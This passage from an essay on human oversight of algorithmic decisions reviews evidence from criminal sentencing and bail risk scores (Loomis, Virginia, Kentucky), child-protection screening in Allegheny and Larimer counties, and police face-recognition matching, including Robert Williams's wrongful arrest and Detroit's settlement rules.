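The best-known legal challenge to these scores is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included a printout from COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe. COMPAS rated his risk of misconduct before trial, reoffending in general, and violent reoffending on a scale of one to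 ten, and he scored high on all three.

The report warned that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor nevertheless cited them as a reason for the sentence. When the judge ruled out probation, he mentioned the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

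Loomis argued on three grounds that using the score to sentence him violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret, so he couldn't check whether the score was accurate. The score described a group of people similar to him, when he was entitled to a sentence based on his own case. It also took his sex into account.

The court answered the secrecy objection by saying that Loomis could at least check the 21 questions and answers listed in the printout, such as how many times the police had arrested him, and could argue that the resulting scores were wrong. This would help him catch a clerical error, but not find out whether the formula gave too much weight to a correct answer. On group data, the court agreed that a sentence determined by the score would raise a due process problem, but thought the score could help a judge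 who weighed it with other information. It accepted the use of sex as a factor because men reoffend more often than women, and a tool that ignored the difference would misclassify both.

The court therefore allowed judges to consider COMPAS, within limits. A judge may use it to help identify low-risk offenders who could avoid prison, to assess whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, and to set the conditions of that supervision. The judge may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, or treat it as the deciding factor on whether supervision would be safe. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

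Any report containing COMPAS scores must now state these limits and warn the judge that:

- Northpointe has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores;
- the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment;
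- Northpointe developed COMPAS for prison and probation staff, not for sentencing.

These warnings tell a judge to be careful but not what to change. The third, for instance, drew on an analysis of defendants in Broward County, Florida, which found that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as higher-risk far more often than white ones. Northpointe disputed the analysis. A judge who has read that warning and sees a Black defendant's score of eight doesn't know whether to treat it as a seven, a five or an eight.

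The justices had trouble understanding the tool as well. In a separate opinion, Justice Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers. She also called the court's refusal to accept a brief from Northpointe a mistake. She would have required every judge who considers a score to explain on the record its strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the case.

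### Is the reasoning circular?

The trial judge later said that without COMPAS "the sentence would have been exactly the same", and the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on this statement when it upheld the sentence. Green considers the reasoning circular. The court wanted judges to use risk scores because they could lead to better decisions, but it approved their use in this case because the score had not changed the sentence. A score can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to show judges a score that may not change any.

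One reply is that a score can make a difference without being the determinative factor. Suppose two people commit similar thefts, and a judge thinks either a short prison term or probation would be fair for both. One has a low risk score and the other a high one, so the judge gives probation only to the first. The score accounts for the difference between their sentences, but it would not have kept either of them out of prison if the crime had been much worse. Chief Justice Roggensack made a similar distinction in her separate opinion, writing that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Brief in Opposition* (2017) used the same distinction when Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case, which the Court declined to do.

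A theory of punishment called limiting retributivism also supports this reply. Under this theory, what an offender deserves sets the upper and lower limits of the sentence, and the judge can consider the risk of reoffending within them. According to *Assessing Risk*, an article in the legal journal Judicature, most approaches to using risk scores at sentencing follow this theory.

The reply shows that the general rule is coherent, since other reasons can support a range of sentences and the score can help the judge choose within it. It is less convincing for the decision in Loomis's own case. At sentencing, the judge named the risk tools among his reasons for refusing probation. The claim that they made no difference came only after Loomis challenged the sentence, and no one could test it. Judges themselves may not know whether a score changed their decision. Green cites experiments in which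 judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to risk, relative to other considerations, after seeing a risk score. An appeal court can check that a judge listed other reasons, but not how much the score influenced the sentence.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia abolished parole in 1994, lengthened sentences for violent crime, and needed to free up prison beds. The legislature set a goal of keeping 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. The state's sentencing commission built a tool to identify the quarter with the lowest risk of a new felony conviction within three years, and introduced it statewide in July 2002. Offenders who scored below a cutoff received a recommendation for diversion, usually probation or a shorter term in jail, but judges could ignore the recommendation.

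Stevenson and Doleac tested whether judges paid attention to the recommendation by comparing offenders who scored just below the cutoff with those just above it. The two groups should be almost identical apart from the recommendation, so a sudden difference in their sentences is probably its effect. Those who narrowly qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges followed only 44% of the recommendations they received.

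Stevenson and Doleac then estimated the effect of introducing the tool by comparing offenders who were eligible for a score with others who were not, before and after the change. Anything else that affected all sentences in 2002, such as a new attitude to crime, should appear in both groups, so subtracting one trend from the other would remove it.

The study found no overall change in how many eligible offenders judges locked up or for how long. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of offenders with the lowest predicted scores but rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. The tool was meant only to make sentences more lenient, but judges apparently treated the lack of a recommendation as a reason to be harsher.

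Stevenson and Doleac found no reliable sign that moving prison time from low-risk to high-risk people reduced crime, though it should still do so by keeping more of those likely to reoffend behind bars. Their main estimate was a rise of about 1 percentage point in new felony convictions within three years. Other measures of reoffending mostly gave no clear result.

Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders had the opposite design. A high score raised the maximum recommended sentence, but a low score did not reduce the recommendation. Yet after the state introduced it, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Several judges told the researchers that releasing someone who reoffends harms a judge's career more than locking up someone who would not have. A low score may have helped judges defend a lenient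 sentence if the person reoffended. If so, the tool changed judges' incentives rather than their knowledge of risk, but Stevenson and Doleac could not confirm this.

These results reflect more than judges' choices. Most felony convictions came from guilty pleas, and prosecutors and defence lawyers often agreed on the sentence in advance. Only about 70% of the people who seemed eligible for the nonviolent tool received a score.

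### Bail in Kentucky

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. It made release without a cash payment the default for defendants at low or moderate risk, but judges could override the default by giving a reason. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, compared bail decisions before and after the change and found that the gap between white and Black defendants had widened.

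Stevenson and Doleac attribute this increase largely to judges in some regions following the recommendations more than judges in others. Suppose judges in a mostly white county start releasing 20 more defendants in every 100, while judges in a county with many more Black defendants release only five more. The racial gap across the state will grow, even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike.

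But Albright also found that, among similar defendants scored as moderate risk, judges were more likely to override the lenient default if the defendant was Black. The discretion that was supposed to correct the algorithm's mistakes thus added a disparity. Green reports a related pattern in several other American jurisdictions, where judges frequently overrode recommendations for release and detained the defendant.

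### The problem of unseen outcomes

It is difficult to tell whether these overrides were mistakes, because nobody learns whether a detained person would have returned for trial and avoided a new arrest. Courts observe those outcomes only for people whom judges release.

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants. The judge releases 80 of them, of whom eight are arrested again, and detains the other 20. If eight of those 20 would also have been arrested, the judge detained people who were four times as risky as those released. If only two would have been, the judge did no better than chance. The court's records would be the same in both cases, so the earlier break-even test, which depends on whether most overrides are corrections, is hard to apply to bail.

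Researchers can get around the problem if courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Imagine a second, more lenient judge with 100 similar defendants, who releases 90, of whom 12 are arrested. That is ten more releases and four more arrests than the first judge had, which suggests that about 40% of the defendants whom only the stricter judge would detain would be arrested if released. This estimate depends on the two groups of defendants being alike, and any estimate is less certain for the ten people whom even the lenient judge detained.

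In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) used differences between judges to evaluate overrides of a bail algorithm in a large American city. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random.

The other 10% of judges were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues offer tentative evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm did not have, and reacted less strongly to especially striking events. So a judge can sometimes know a better answer than the algorithm, but most judges in the study could not tell when they did. A court that gives every judge the same power to override the algorithm gets far more bad overrides than good ones.

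### A randomised trial in Dane County

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2023) reports a more direct study in Dane County, Wisconsin. It examined the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool that scores a defendant's risk of missing court and of committing a new crime, and warns of possible violence. The judge received the assessment before deciding on bail in a randomly chosen share of cases, and decided without it in the rest. The analysis covered 1,891 arrests.

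Chance determined which cases came with an assessment, so the two groups should be alike in every other respect. Imai and colleagues found that providing the assessment made little difference overall to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. Random assignment shows what happens when a judge sees a score, but it still leaves some outcomes unseen, such as how a defendant who had to pay cash bail would have behaved without that requirement.

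*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis of the trial, found that the assessment did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, but that following the algorithm alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge's. The Dane County judge may therefore have been sensible to ignore most of its advice. Neither this trial in one county nor the study by Angelova and colleagues can settle how judges elsewhere perform, since both the judges and the algorithms differ.

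### Aims that the score leaves out

Even if researchers knew every outcome, they would still have to decide what counts as a mistake. A risk score predicts a single outcome, while a judge at sentencing must also consider what the offender deserves, whether punishment will deter others, and whether the offender might reform.

The difference between risk and blame is clearest for young offenders. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so young people get high scores, but many judges consider them less blameworthy because they are immature. In Virginia, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older ones with the same score and the same recommended sentence. This leniency helps explain why the tool did not reduce crime. It is a poor use of discretion if the aim is to reduce reoffending, but it may be right if the aim is to punish people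 according to their responsibility.

Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. Relative to older defendants, those under 23 would have become 15 percentage points more likely to be locked up, instead of the actual 4. In the final version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but led to longer sentences for the young.

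Other aims do not justify every override. Stevenson and Doleac built their own prediction of reoffending to test whether judges departed from the official score because they had noticed risks it missed, and found no evidence of this. Among people not recommended for diversion, judges were also about 3 percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants than white defendants with similar scores and recommended sentences, a gap that no accepted aim of sentencing explains. Judges have fewer legitimate aims to balance at a bail hearing, so an override that predicts badly is harder to defend there.

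American judges have more often failed by overriding the algorithm when it would have done better, whereas the Patriot crew and the Polish job-centre clerks went along with the computer's output. Judges in Virginia rejected 56% of the algorithm's recommendations for diversion. Their discretion brought no detectable gain in public safety, even though so many overrides make their involvement look meaningful.

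A court would need to know the reasons for these overrides to judge them properly. Virginia requires a written explanation for any sentence outside the guidelines, but a recommendation for diversion only adds a more lenient option to the sentences that already comply. Judges therefore have to explain why they divert an offender without a recommendation, but not why they lock up a low-risk offender despite one.

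## Child-protection screening in Allegheny County

Most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but some of the best evidence in favour of human oversight comes from child-protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. These workers answer a hotline for reports of abuse and neglect. State law requires an investigation of some reports, such as those of sexual abuse, but for many others the worker decides whether to investigate. A wrong decision can leave a child in danger or send an investigator to the home of a family that has done nothing wrong.

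### How the tool scores a call

Allegheny County's child-protection screeners have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. The screener takes down the report, checks the names against the county's records and runs the tool, which gives a score from 1 to 20. The developers built the first version from nearly 77,000 past reports and 800 types of administrative data, according to the county's review of research on its own tool (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024).

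That version predicted whether a court would order each child's removal from home within two years and whether someone would report the child again. It converted each prediction into a score by ranking the children, and the riskiest twentieth scored 20. The worker saw the highest score that any child in the family received on either prediction. For example, if a teacher called about a boy whose highest score was 9, and his baby sister's was 16, the worker saw 16.

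The tool calculates its scores from records of the family's earlier contact with child protection, welfare, the criminal justice system and mental health services. The worker can look up the same records, and she has also heard what the teacher said. She can ask how the boy seemed that morning, or whether anything has changed at home.

If any child scored 18 or more for removal, the tool marked the call as a "mandatory screen-in". The worker could still decline to investigate if a supervisor approved. Other overrides did not need this approval.

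### A fault in the scores

Some time after the launch, the software was found to have a fault. When calculating a score, it sometimes retrieved zeros from the database instead of the true figures, so a mother with several earlier reports might appear to have none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to study whether workers follow a score when it is wrong.

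The researchers compared the score each worker had seen with one recalculated later from corrected data. For example, two families' calls might both have shown a 13, when the correct score was 13 for one and 18 for the other. If workers relied only on the score they saw, they would investigate both kinds of family equally often. A difference in investigation rates would suggest that they were using other information.

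The analysis covered 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017. It left out calls without a score, calls the county was legally required to investigate, and calls about families already under investigation.

| Calls | Share that workers investigated |
|---|---|
| Should have had a mandatory flag, before the tool existed | 58% |
| Should have had a mandatory flag, after the launch | 71% |
| Showed a mandatory flag | 66% |
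| Showed a mandatory flag by mistake | 57% |
| Showed a score of 11–15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Showed a score of 11–15 that was correct or too high | Around 30% |

Workers investigated about 45% of all calls both before and after the tool's launch, but their choices moved closer to its predictions, so they had not ignored it. They also investigated families whose displayed scores were too low about twice as often as other families with similar displayed scores. Among families that should have had a mandatory flag, they investigated roughly the same share even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

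The later decisions of investigators, who never see the score, support the workers' judgement. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11–15, investigators opened a case for services in more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

The evidence is weaker for scores that were too high, where workers clearly adjusted only at the top of the scale. Even there, they overrode only 43% of the tool's mistaken flags and investigated the rest of those families. They overrode 34% of all flags. At those rates, most overrides would have corrected the fault only if more than about 40% of the flags were mistaken. That seems unlikely because most displayed scores were right or nearly right.

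But a correct score of 18 doesn't mean a family needs an investigation. An investigator may have visited last month, or the caller may be describing something that isn't neglect. Some overrides of correct flags were therefore probably good decisions, and applying the break-even test to these overrides requires knowing which ones were good.

The results also do not show that workers noticed the fault. The screen displayed only a score, without the figures behind it. More likely, workers read the family's history in the file and made up their own minds. This worked because the tool had lost information that the workers still had. If the tool had instead given far too much weight to an old drug conviction, reading the file would not have revealed the mistake so easily.

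Some scores also changed on recalculation because details of the case had changed since the call, for example if staff had identified a different adult as the alleged perpetrator. If an investigation uncovered such details, the decision to investigate could have affected the recalculated score. De-Arteaga and colleagues expected these changes to matter less than the false zeros.

### Whether workers made the tool fairer

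Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared the decisions that the tool's predictions implied with those that workers made. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), they found that the tool's decisions were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding some of its decisions.

The county defends the tool with a different comparison, of racial gaps before and after its launch. Its 2024 review cites an evaluation by three authors, two of whom had helped develop the tool. In that evaluation, the gap between the shares of Black and white children whom the county investigated fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8 among the highest-risk reports.

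These findings can both be true because they use different baselines. Cheng and colleagues compared workers using the tool with the tool alone, while the evaluation compared them with workers alone. Workers and the tool may each have corrected some of the other's bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues found only slight changes in the first 17 months, with investigations falling for Black children and rising for white children.

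However, a smaller gap is not always fairer. If workers narrow it by dismissing reports about Black children who are in danger, those children are worse off. To rule this out, researchers would need to know what later happened to the children, including those whose cases nobody investigated.

Critics also object to the tool's data. Its sources include records of Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), addiction treatment, jail and probation, according to an Associated Press report on the Pulitzer Center's website. A family that pays for private treatment appears in fewer of these records. A worker who thinks of this can allow for it in a single case, but she has no similar file on the wealthier family to compare.

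### A randomised trial in Colorado

The best evidence on children's safety comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), which tested a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado. Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the Allegheny project, also led the team that designed this tool, which used past records but not the current allegation. A child with a score of 20 had about a 48% chance of entering foster care within two years, compared with less than 0.5% for a child with a score of 1.

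Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and had to agree on whether to investigate. For 17 months from November 2020, a randomized trial determined whether the teams could see a family's scores. The trial covered 4,681 children. Grimon and Mills compared the hospital records of children whose scores were visible to the teams with those of children whose scores were hidden, from 30 days after the first report onward.

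Children whose scores were available to the teams had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, a drop of about 34 per 1,000 children from 166. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 43% fewer admissions to 2% more.

An index combining six kinds of hospital visit also fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a drop that was just statistically significant at the usual threshold. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures in advance, but not the way of combining them. All six fell, but none of the individual drops was statistically significant.

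The teams investigated about the same number of families as before and did not shift their investigations towards those with high scores, so following the tool does not explain this result. But the children they chose not to investigate went on to have less of this hospital care than similar children in the control group, which suggests that the teams were choosing better. Their notes also referred more often to siblings, custody and changes over time. The score may have saved them from searching old files, so they could concentrate on new information. It may also have reminded them to consider the family's history, and the trial cannot separate these explanations.

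The trial tested the benefit of giving people a tool. Human oversight raises the reverse question of whether people improve on what the tool would do alone. Grimon and Mills could not legally let the tool decide, so they simulated its decisions. They assumed that the county would investigate the 30% of control-group children with the highest scores, and that leaving out children whom workers had investigated would do no harm. The second assumption favored the tool. Even so, under realistic estimates of how much an investigation helps, the simulated results were slightly worse than those of teams with the tool, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

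So the trial supports complementarity but does not prove it. It is also a single trial in one mostly white county, part of a research programme led by the tool's designers.

### Pressure to agree and uncertain outcomes

In interviews by Kawakami and colleagues (2022), summarised in the county's review, some call workers said they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing with it required. They also didn't know which data went into the scores, and some ran the tool again with slightly different details to find out.

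Workers may disagree with a score for poor reasons too. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm relied too heavily on the past and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision. Knowing context that the algorithm lacks is what makes a human check useful, but workers could raise these objections to almost any score.

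It is even harder to tell whether the decisions in Allegheny County made children safer. During the period De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, the share of investigated reports that led to a new case for services rose from 18% to 21%, which suggests that workers were choosing more families who needed help. But Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2023) found that the share fell by 8 percentage points after a later version of the tool was introduced, although workers were investigating more high-risk families. Policy changes may explain part of the fall, since the share also dropped for a separate category of reports.

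Opening a case does not show that the case helped the child. Because the tool predicts removal from home, it learns from decisions by officials and courts. It could predict those decisions well but still miss abuse that the authorities never discovered.

### Why these workers may have done better

De-Arteaga and colleagues emphasise that workers had independent information. They could hear the call, and they had access to the original records and time to read them. Grimon and Mills likewise think it helped that the Colorado teams had information the tool lacked, and knew what that information was.

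Experience probably also mattered. Everyone who worked on the Allegheny hotline before August 2016 had learned to assess a family without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people hired later would do as well. Bainbridge had the same worry about operators of automated plants.

The workers also had the power to disagree and used it. Together with their supervisors, they declined to investigate about a third of the calls with a mandatory flag. The Polish job-centre clerks formally had a similar power but hardly ever used it.

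These advantages do not guarantee good overrides, since judges have most of them too. Part of the contrast with judges may come from how researchers measured success. Angelova and colleagues compared judges' decisions with what defendants later did, whereas De-Arteaga and colleagues mainly compared workers' decisions with a corrected version of the same algorithm. Workers could do well by that second standard and still be poor at predicting harm.

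### What has happened to the tool since

The county introduced a second version of its screening tool in December 2018, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). Later versions stopped predicting repeat reports, because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

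By 2024, the rules for using the score had also changed. A score of 18 or more put a family with a child under 16 into a "high-risk protocol", and a score of 12 or less put a family whose children were all at least seven into a "low-risk protocol". For high-risk families, the worker saw the label instead of a number, and the software set the default decision to "investigate". For low-risk families, the default was "do not investigate". Supervisors could override either default and regularly did.

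The low-risk default could weaken oversight in the cases where it had worked best. In 2016 and 2017, workers were especially good at recognising when a family's score was too low. If a worker now accepts the default in such a case, nobody investigates. Staff turnover may also have left fewer workers with experience from before the tool was introduced.

In October 2026, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still described the tool as in use. The page says the score estimates the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, while the county's 2024 review says it estimates the likelihood of a court-ordered removal. The difference matters to a worker deciding how much weight to give the score.

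In January 2023, the Associated Press reported in *Child welfare algorithm faces Justice Department scrutiny* that the Justice Department was looking into whether the tool discriminated against families with disabilities. According to *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an advocacy article critical of such tools, the inquiry had produced no public findings by July 2026. The article also describes a new $6 million federal programme to help child welfare agencies try predictive tools, including for decisions about hotline calls.

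In its 2024 review, eight years after the tool's launch, the county planned to tell call workers when their overrides were likely to improve or weaken decisions. It also listed an evaluation of the tool's effect on child safety among its future tasks.

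## Officers checking face-recognition matches

The child-protection workers in Allegheny County could hear the caller and read the family's records. A police officer who checks a face-recognition match may have only the two photographs that the software has already compared. If she approves a wrong match, she may have trusted the software too much. But she may also have compared the faces carefully and been mistaken, because people are surprisingly bad at judging whether two photographs show the same stranger. A warning about automation bias would not help an officer who cannot see the difference between the faces.

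### How a search finds look-alikes

A search starts with a picture of an unknown person, such as a frame from a shop's security camera. The software converts the face into a list of numbers, typically 128 to 512 of them (Carragher and Hancock, 2022, *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*). It compares these numbers with those for every photograph in a database and returns the most similar faces, ranked and often scored. A person then reviews this candidate list and decides whether any of the faces belongs to the unknown person.

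If the wanted person is not in the database, every candidate is wrong. These candidates are hard to reject because the software selects the faces most similar to the wanted person's. A database of a million people may contain several strangers who resemble the person closely, whereas the closest match among a few dozen people may not look much like the person.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, concluded that searching very large databases makes the human reviewer's task much harder. Their participants were wrong more than half the time when reviewing candidates that software had chosen from more than a million Australian passport photographs. Participants in an older experiment, where people had compiled the sets of faces from a much smaller collection, were wrong about 30% of the time.

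### Passport officers and unfamiliar faces

To learn whether people can do this task, researchers have to test them without a machine's answer to follow. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports such a test at the Sydney Passport Office. Students went to the desks of 30 officers and presented a card with a code number. When the officer typed in the number, a laptop showed, for ten seconds, a photograph of either that student or a similar-looking one.

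The officers rejected 6% of the genuine photographs and accepted 14% of the false ones. The test was fairly easy because the photographs were only a few days old and the experimenters had to choose each impostor from a small, diverse group. Passport photographs can be ten years old, and a real fraudster can look for someone who resembles him.

The 2015 study tested officers on candidate lists. Participants had 18 seconds to find a passport applicant among eight faces or decide that the applicant was not there. The table shows the average share of correct answers on this task and on a standard face-matching test from the 2014 study.

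| Task | Untrained people | Ordinary passport staff | Specialist examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether two photographs taken minutes apart show the same person | 81.3% | 79.2% | Not tested |
| Find the applicant among eight candidates, or reject all eight | 47.6% | 48.1% | 69.1% |

Half of the lists did not include the applicant, so someone who always answered "not there" would have scored 50%, slightly more than the ordinary staff. (That person would also have caught no fraud.)

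The ordinary staff had worked at the passport office for an average of about eight years and checked around 60 candidate lists a day, but those with longer service were no more accurate. White and colleagues suggest that experience did not help because officers rarely get feedback. An officer who accepts an impostor's photograph issues the passport and usually does not learn of the mistake.

Nearly all the officers in the 2014 study had also taken a short course in comparing faces one feature at a time. The course had no measurable benefit.

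The specialist examiners did much better, mainly because they picked the wrong person less often. They were about as likely as everyone else to say that the applicant was absent when he was present. Their skill is useful in police work, where picking the wrong person can lead to a wrongful arrest. But the study included only seven examiners and could not establish why they were better. They had more training and worked alongside other specialists who could give them feedback, and people with a talent for the job may have been more likely to stay in it.

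Selecting reviewers for ability looks more promising than relying on experience, because people differ so much. In the 2015 study, individual passport staff scored from 20% to 85%. In the 2014 study, officers who scored higher on the standard test also caught more of the false photographs at their desks. Employers could therefore give applicants such a test, at little cost, before hiring them as reviewers.

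### When the software has already answered

Carragher and Hancock measured people's ability separately from their deference to a system in five experiments with members of the British public. Participants first judged pairs of faces alone. Some then judged more pairs after seeing the decisions of a simulated system, which was based on the performance of a real one and was right more than 90% of the time. They were more accurate than they had been alone, but still less accurate than the system by itself.

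To improve on a system that is right 90% of the time, a reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one, and the participants fell short of this. In one experiment, the system made mistakes only on the easiest pairs of faces, each of which at least 89% of people could judge correctly on their own. Participants still often left these mistakes uncorrected, so inability to judge the pairs cannot have been the main reason.

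A wrong answer from the software can also be worse than no answer. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) labelled some pairs of faces "same" or "different" and others "unresolved". Participants were generally more accurate on the unresolved pairs than on those labelled wrongly.

People can defer more to software when they are less able to do the task themselves. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* describes an experiment in which software's decisions swayed people more when the faces wore masks, which made the faces harder to match. An officer comparing a passport photograph with a blurred security image may be swayed in a similar way.

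However, some people do improve on the system's accuracy, which the average doesn't show. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* found that a relatively skilled group performed better with a simulated system than the system did alone, although researchers have not yet tested such people with the best current software.

Software often displays a similarity score as well. Stewart and Kukucka (2025) tested its effect in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. They showed 149 members of the American public a security-camera image of a robber and photos, found online, of three presumably innocent people as candidates. They randomly gave the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84.

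Participants rated the candidate with a score of 98 as more similar to the robber than the candidate with a score of 84 (4.21 versus 3.20 on a scale from 1 to 7). But the scores did not affect whom they identified, and each of the three candidates received about a third of the identifications. The larger problem was that 74% of participants identified somebody, although none of the candidates was the robber.

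In a second task, Stewart and Kukucka randomly assigned background information instead of scores, and this time it affected participants' choices. Of the participants who identified someone, 51% chose the man who had supposedly committed similar crimes, and 23% chose the man who had supposedly served in the Coast Guard. The two tasks differed in other ways, including the race of the men pictured, so they do not show that a criminal record influences people more than a score does.

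The participants were not professionals, but many real users have little training either. Stewart and Kukucka cite a report that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it.

### Live trials in London

London's Metropolitan Police tested live face recognition between 2016 and 2019. Cameras scanned people in the street and sent an alert when a face resembled someone on a watchlist. An officer in a control room looked at both pictures before anyone stopped the person. British law already restricted significant police decisions based solely on automated processing. Fussey and Murray observed six of the ten trials and analysed 42 matches for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019).

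| Stage | Number of matches |
|---|---|
| Officers judged the match not credible | 16 |
| Officers judged it credible but lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was wrong | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was right | 8 |

Officers were supposed to approve a match if it was correct "on the balance of probability", meaning more likely than not. Yet only 36% of the people they stopped had been correctly matched. With just 22 stops, chance could explain some of this shortfall, but Fussey and Murray also saw a "presumption to intervene". In the first two trials the researchers observed, officers approved all five matches they reviewed, and every one was wrong. Officers did not reject a match until almost halfway through the third trial.

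The review probably still prevented some mistaken stops. If all 16 rejected matches were wrong, the officers caught about half of the software's errors without rejecting a correct match. But nobody checked who the people in those matches were, so the police may have wanted some of them.

The later check in the street was much better at exposing errors because it used new information. Officers asked for an identity document or scanned the person's fingerprints. A mistaken match could end with a short conversation, although even that intrudes on someone who has done nothing wrong. Police had greatly expanded their use of the technology by February 2026, according to *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026), a London Assembly press release about a Green Party politician's criticism of the technology.

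### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. A face-recognition search using an image from the shop's security camera returned a list of candidates that included an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams, who was not the thief. An examiner selected him as an investigative lead.

A detective then arranged a photographic line-up for a woman who worked for a security contractor and had seen the theft only on video. She picked out Williams. A magistrate approved a warrant, and in January 2020 police arrested him outside his home and held him for about 30 hours.

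Several people had reviewed the case, but the line-up added almost no evidence beyond the search result. The contractor was comparing the thief's image with Williams's face, as the software had already done. Because the software had selected Williams for his resemblance to the thief, he was likely to stand out among the other photographs. Even a real eyewitness might have chosen him for that reason.

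Detroit's police chief at the time, James Craig, blamed sloppy detective work. Williams's lawyers agreed that the detective was at fault. According to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a case page from the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him, the lawsuit accused the detective of misleading the magistrate by leaving information out of the warrant application. But it also accused the city of having no policy on face recognition and failing to train its officers in the risks, problems that blaming the detective alone would have left in place.

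### Detroit's new rules

In June 2024 the city settled the case without admitting liability. It agreed to pay Williams $300,000, as Ed White of the Associated Press (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. The settlement, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), also committed the police to new rules, which the court can enforce for four years.

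| Williams's case | The new rule |
|---|---|
| Police used face recognition to investigate shoplifting | They may use it only for serious violent crimes and the most serious home invasions |
| The match led directly to a line-up | A supervisor must first confirm that independent, reliable evidence points to the suspect |
| The person who viewed the line-up had seen only the video | Only someone who saw the offender in person may view a line-up |
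| The match and the line-up led to an arrest | Police need further independent evidence, such as DNA or phone data |

These rules require evidence that does not come from the resemblance, so they don't depend on anyone becoming better at comparing faces. Such evidence is what made the street checks in London effective. Police also had to audit cases going back to 2017 and notify prosecutors of any arrest or warrant based only on a match, or only on a match and a line-up.

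The settlement also requires every report of a match to carry a warning, in capital letters, that the match is not a positive identification. But according to the ACLU of Maryland, police had received such a warning in most of the known cases in which a wrong match led to a wrongful arrest.

A more useful requirement is to disclose how many other photographs of the same person are in the database. If the database has five pictures of a man and the software matched only one, the resemblance may be due more to that picture's lighting or angle than to his face.

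Police need approval from two examiners, a supervisor and two commanding officers before arresting someone on the basis of a lead. The department had introduced an earlier policy with three independent sign-offs after Williams's arrest, according to its statement to Michigan Public, quoted in *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). But in February 2023 its officers arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking she had not committed, after a search returned her photograph.

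### Washington State's rule and the value of a second reviewer

Washington State's 2020 law on face recognition depends more on the reviewer, who must have training and the authority to change the decision. It is one of the policies in Green's collection that call for "meaningful" human review. Most of the passport staff in Sydney had training and made identity decisions every day, yet those who reviewed candidate lists got about half of them wrong.

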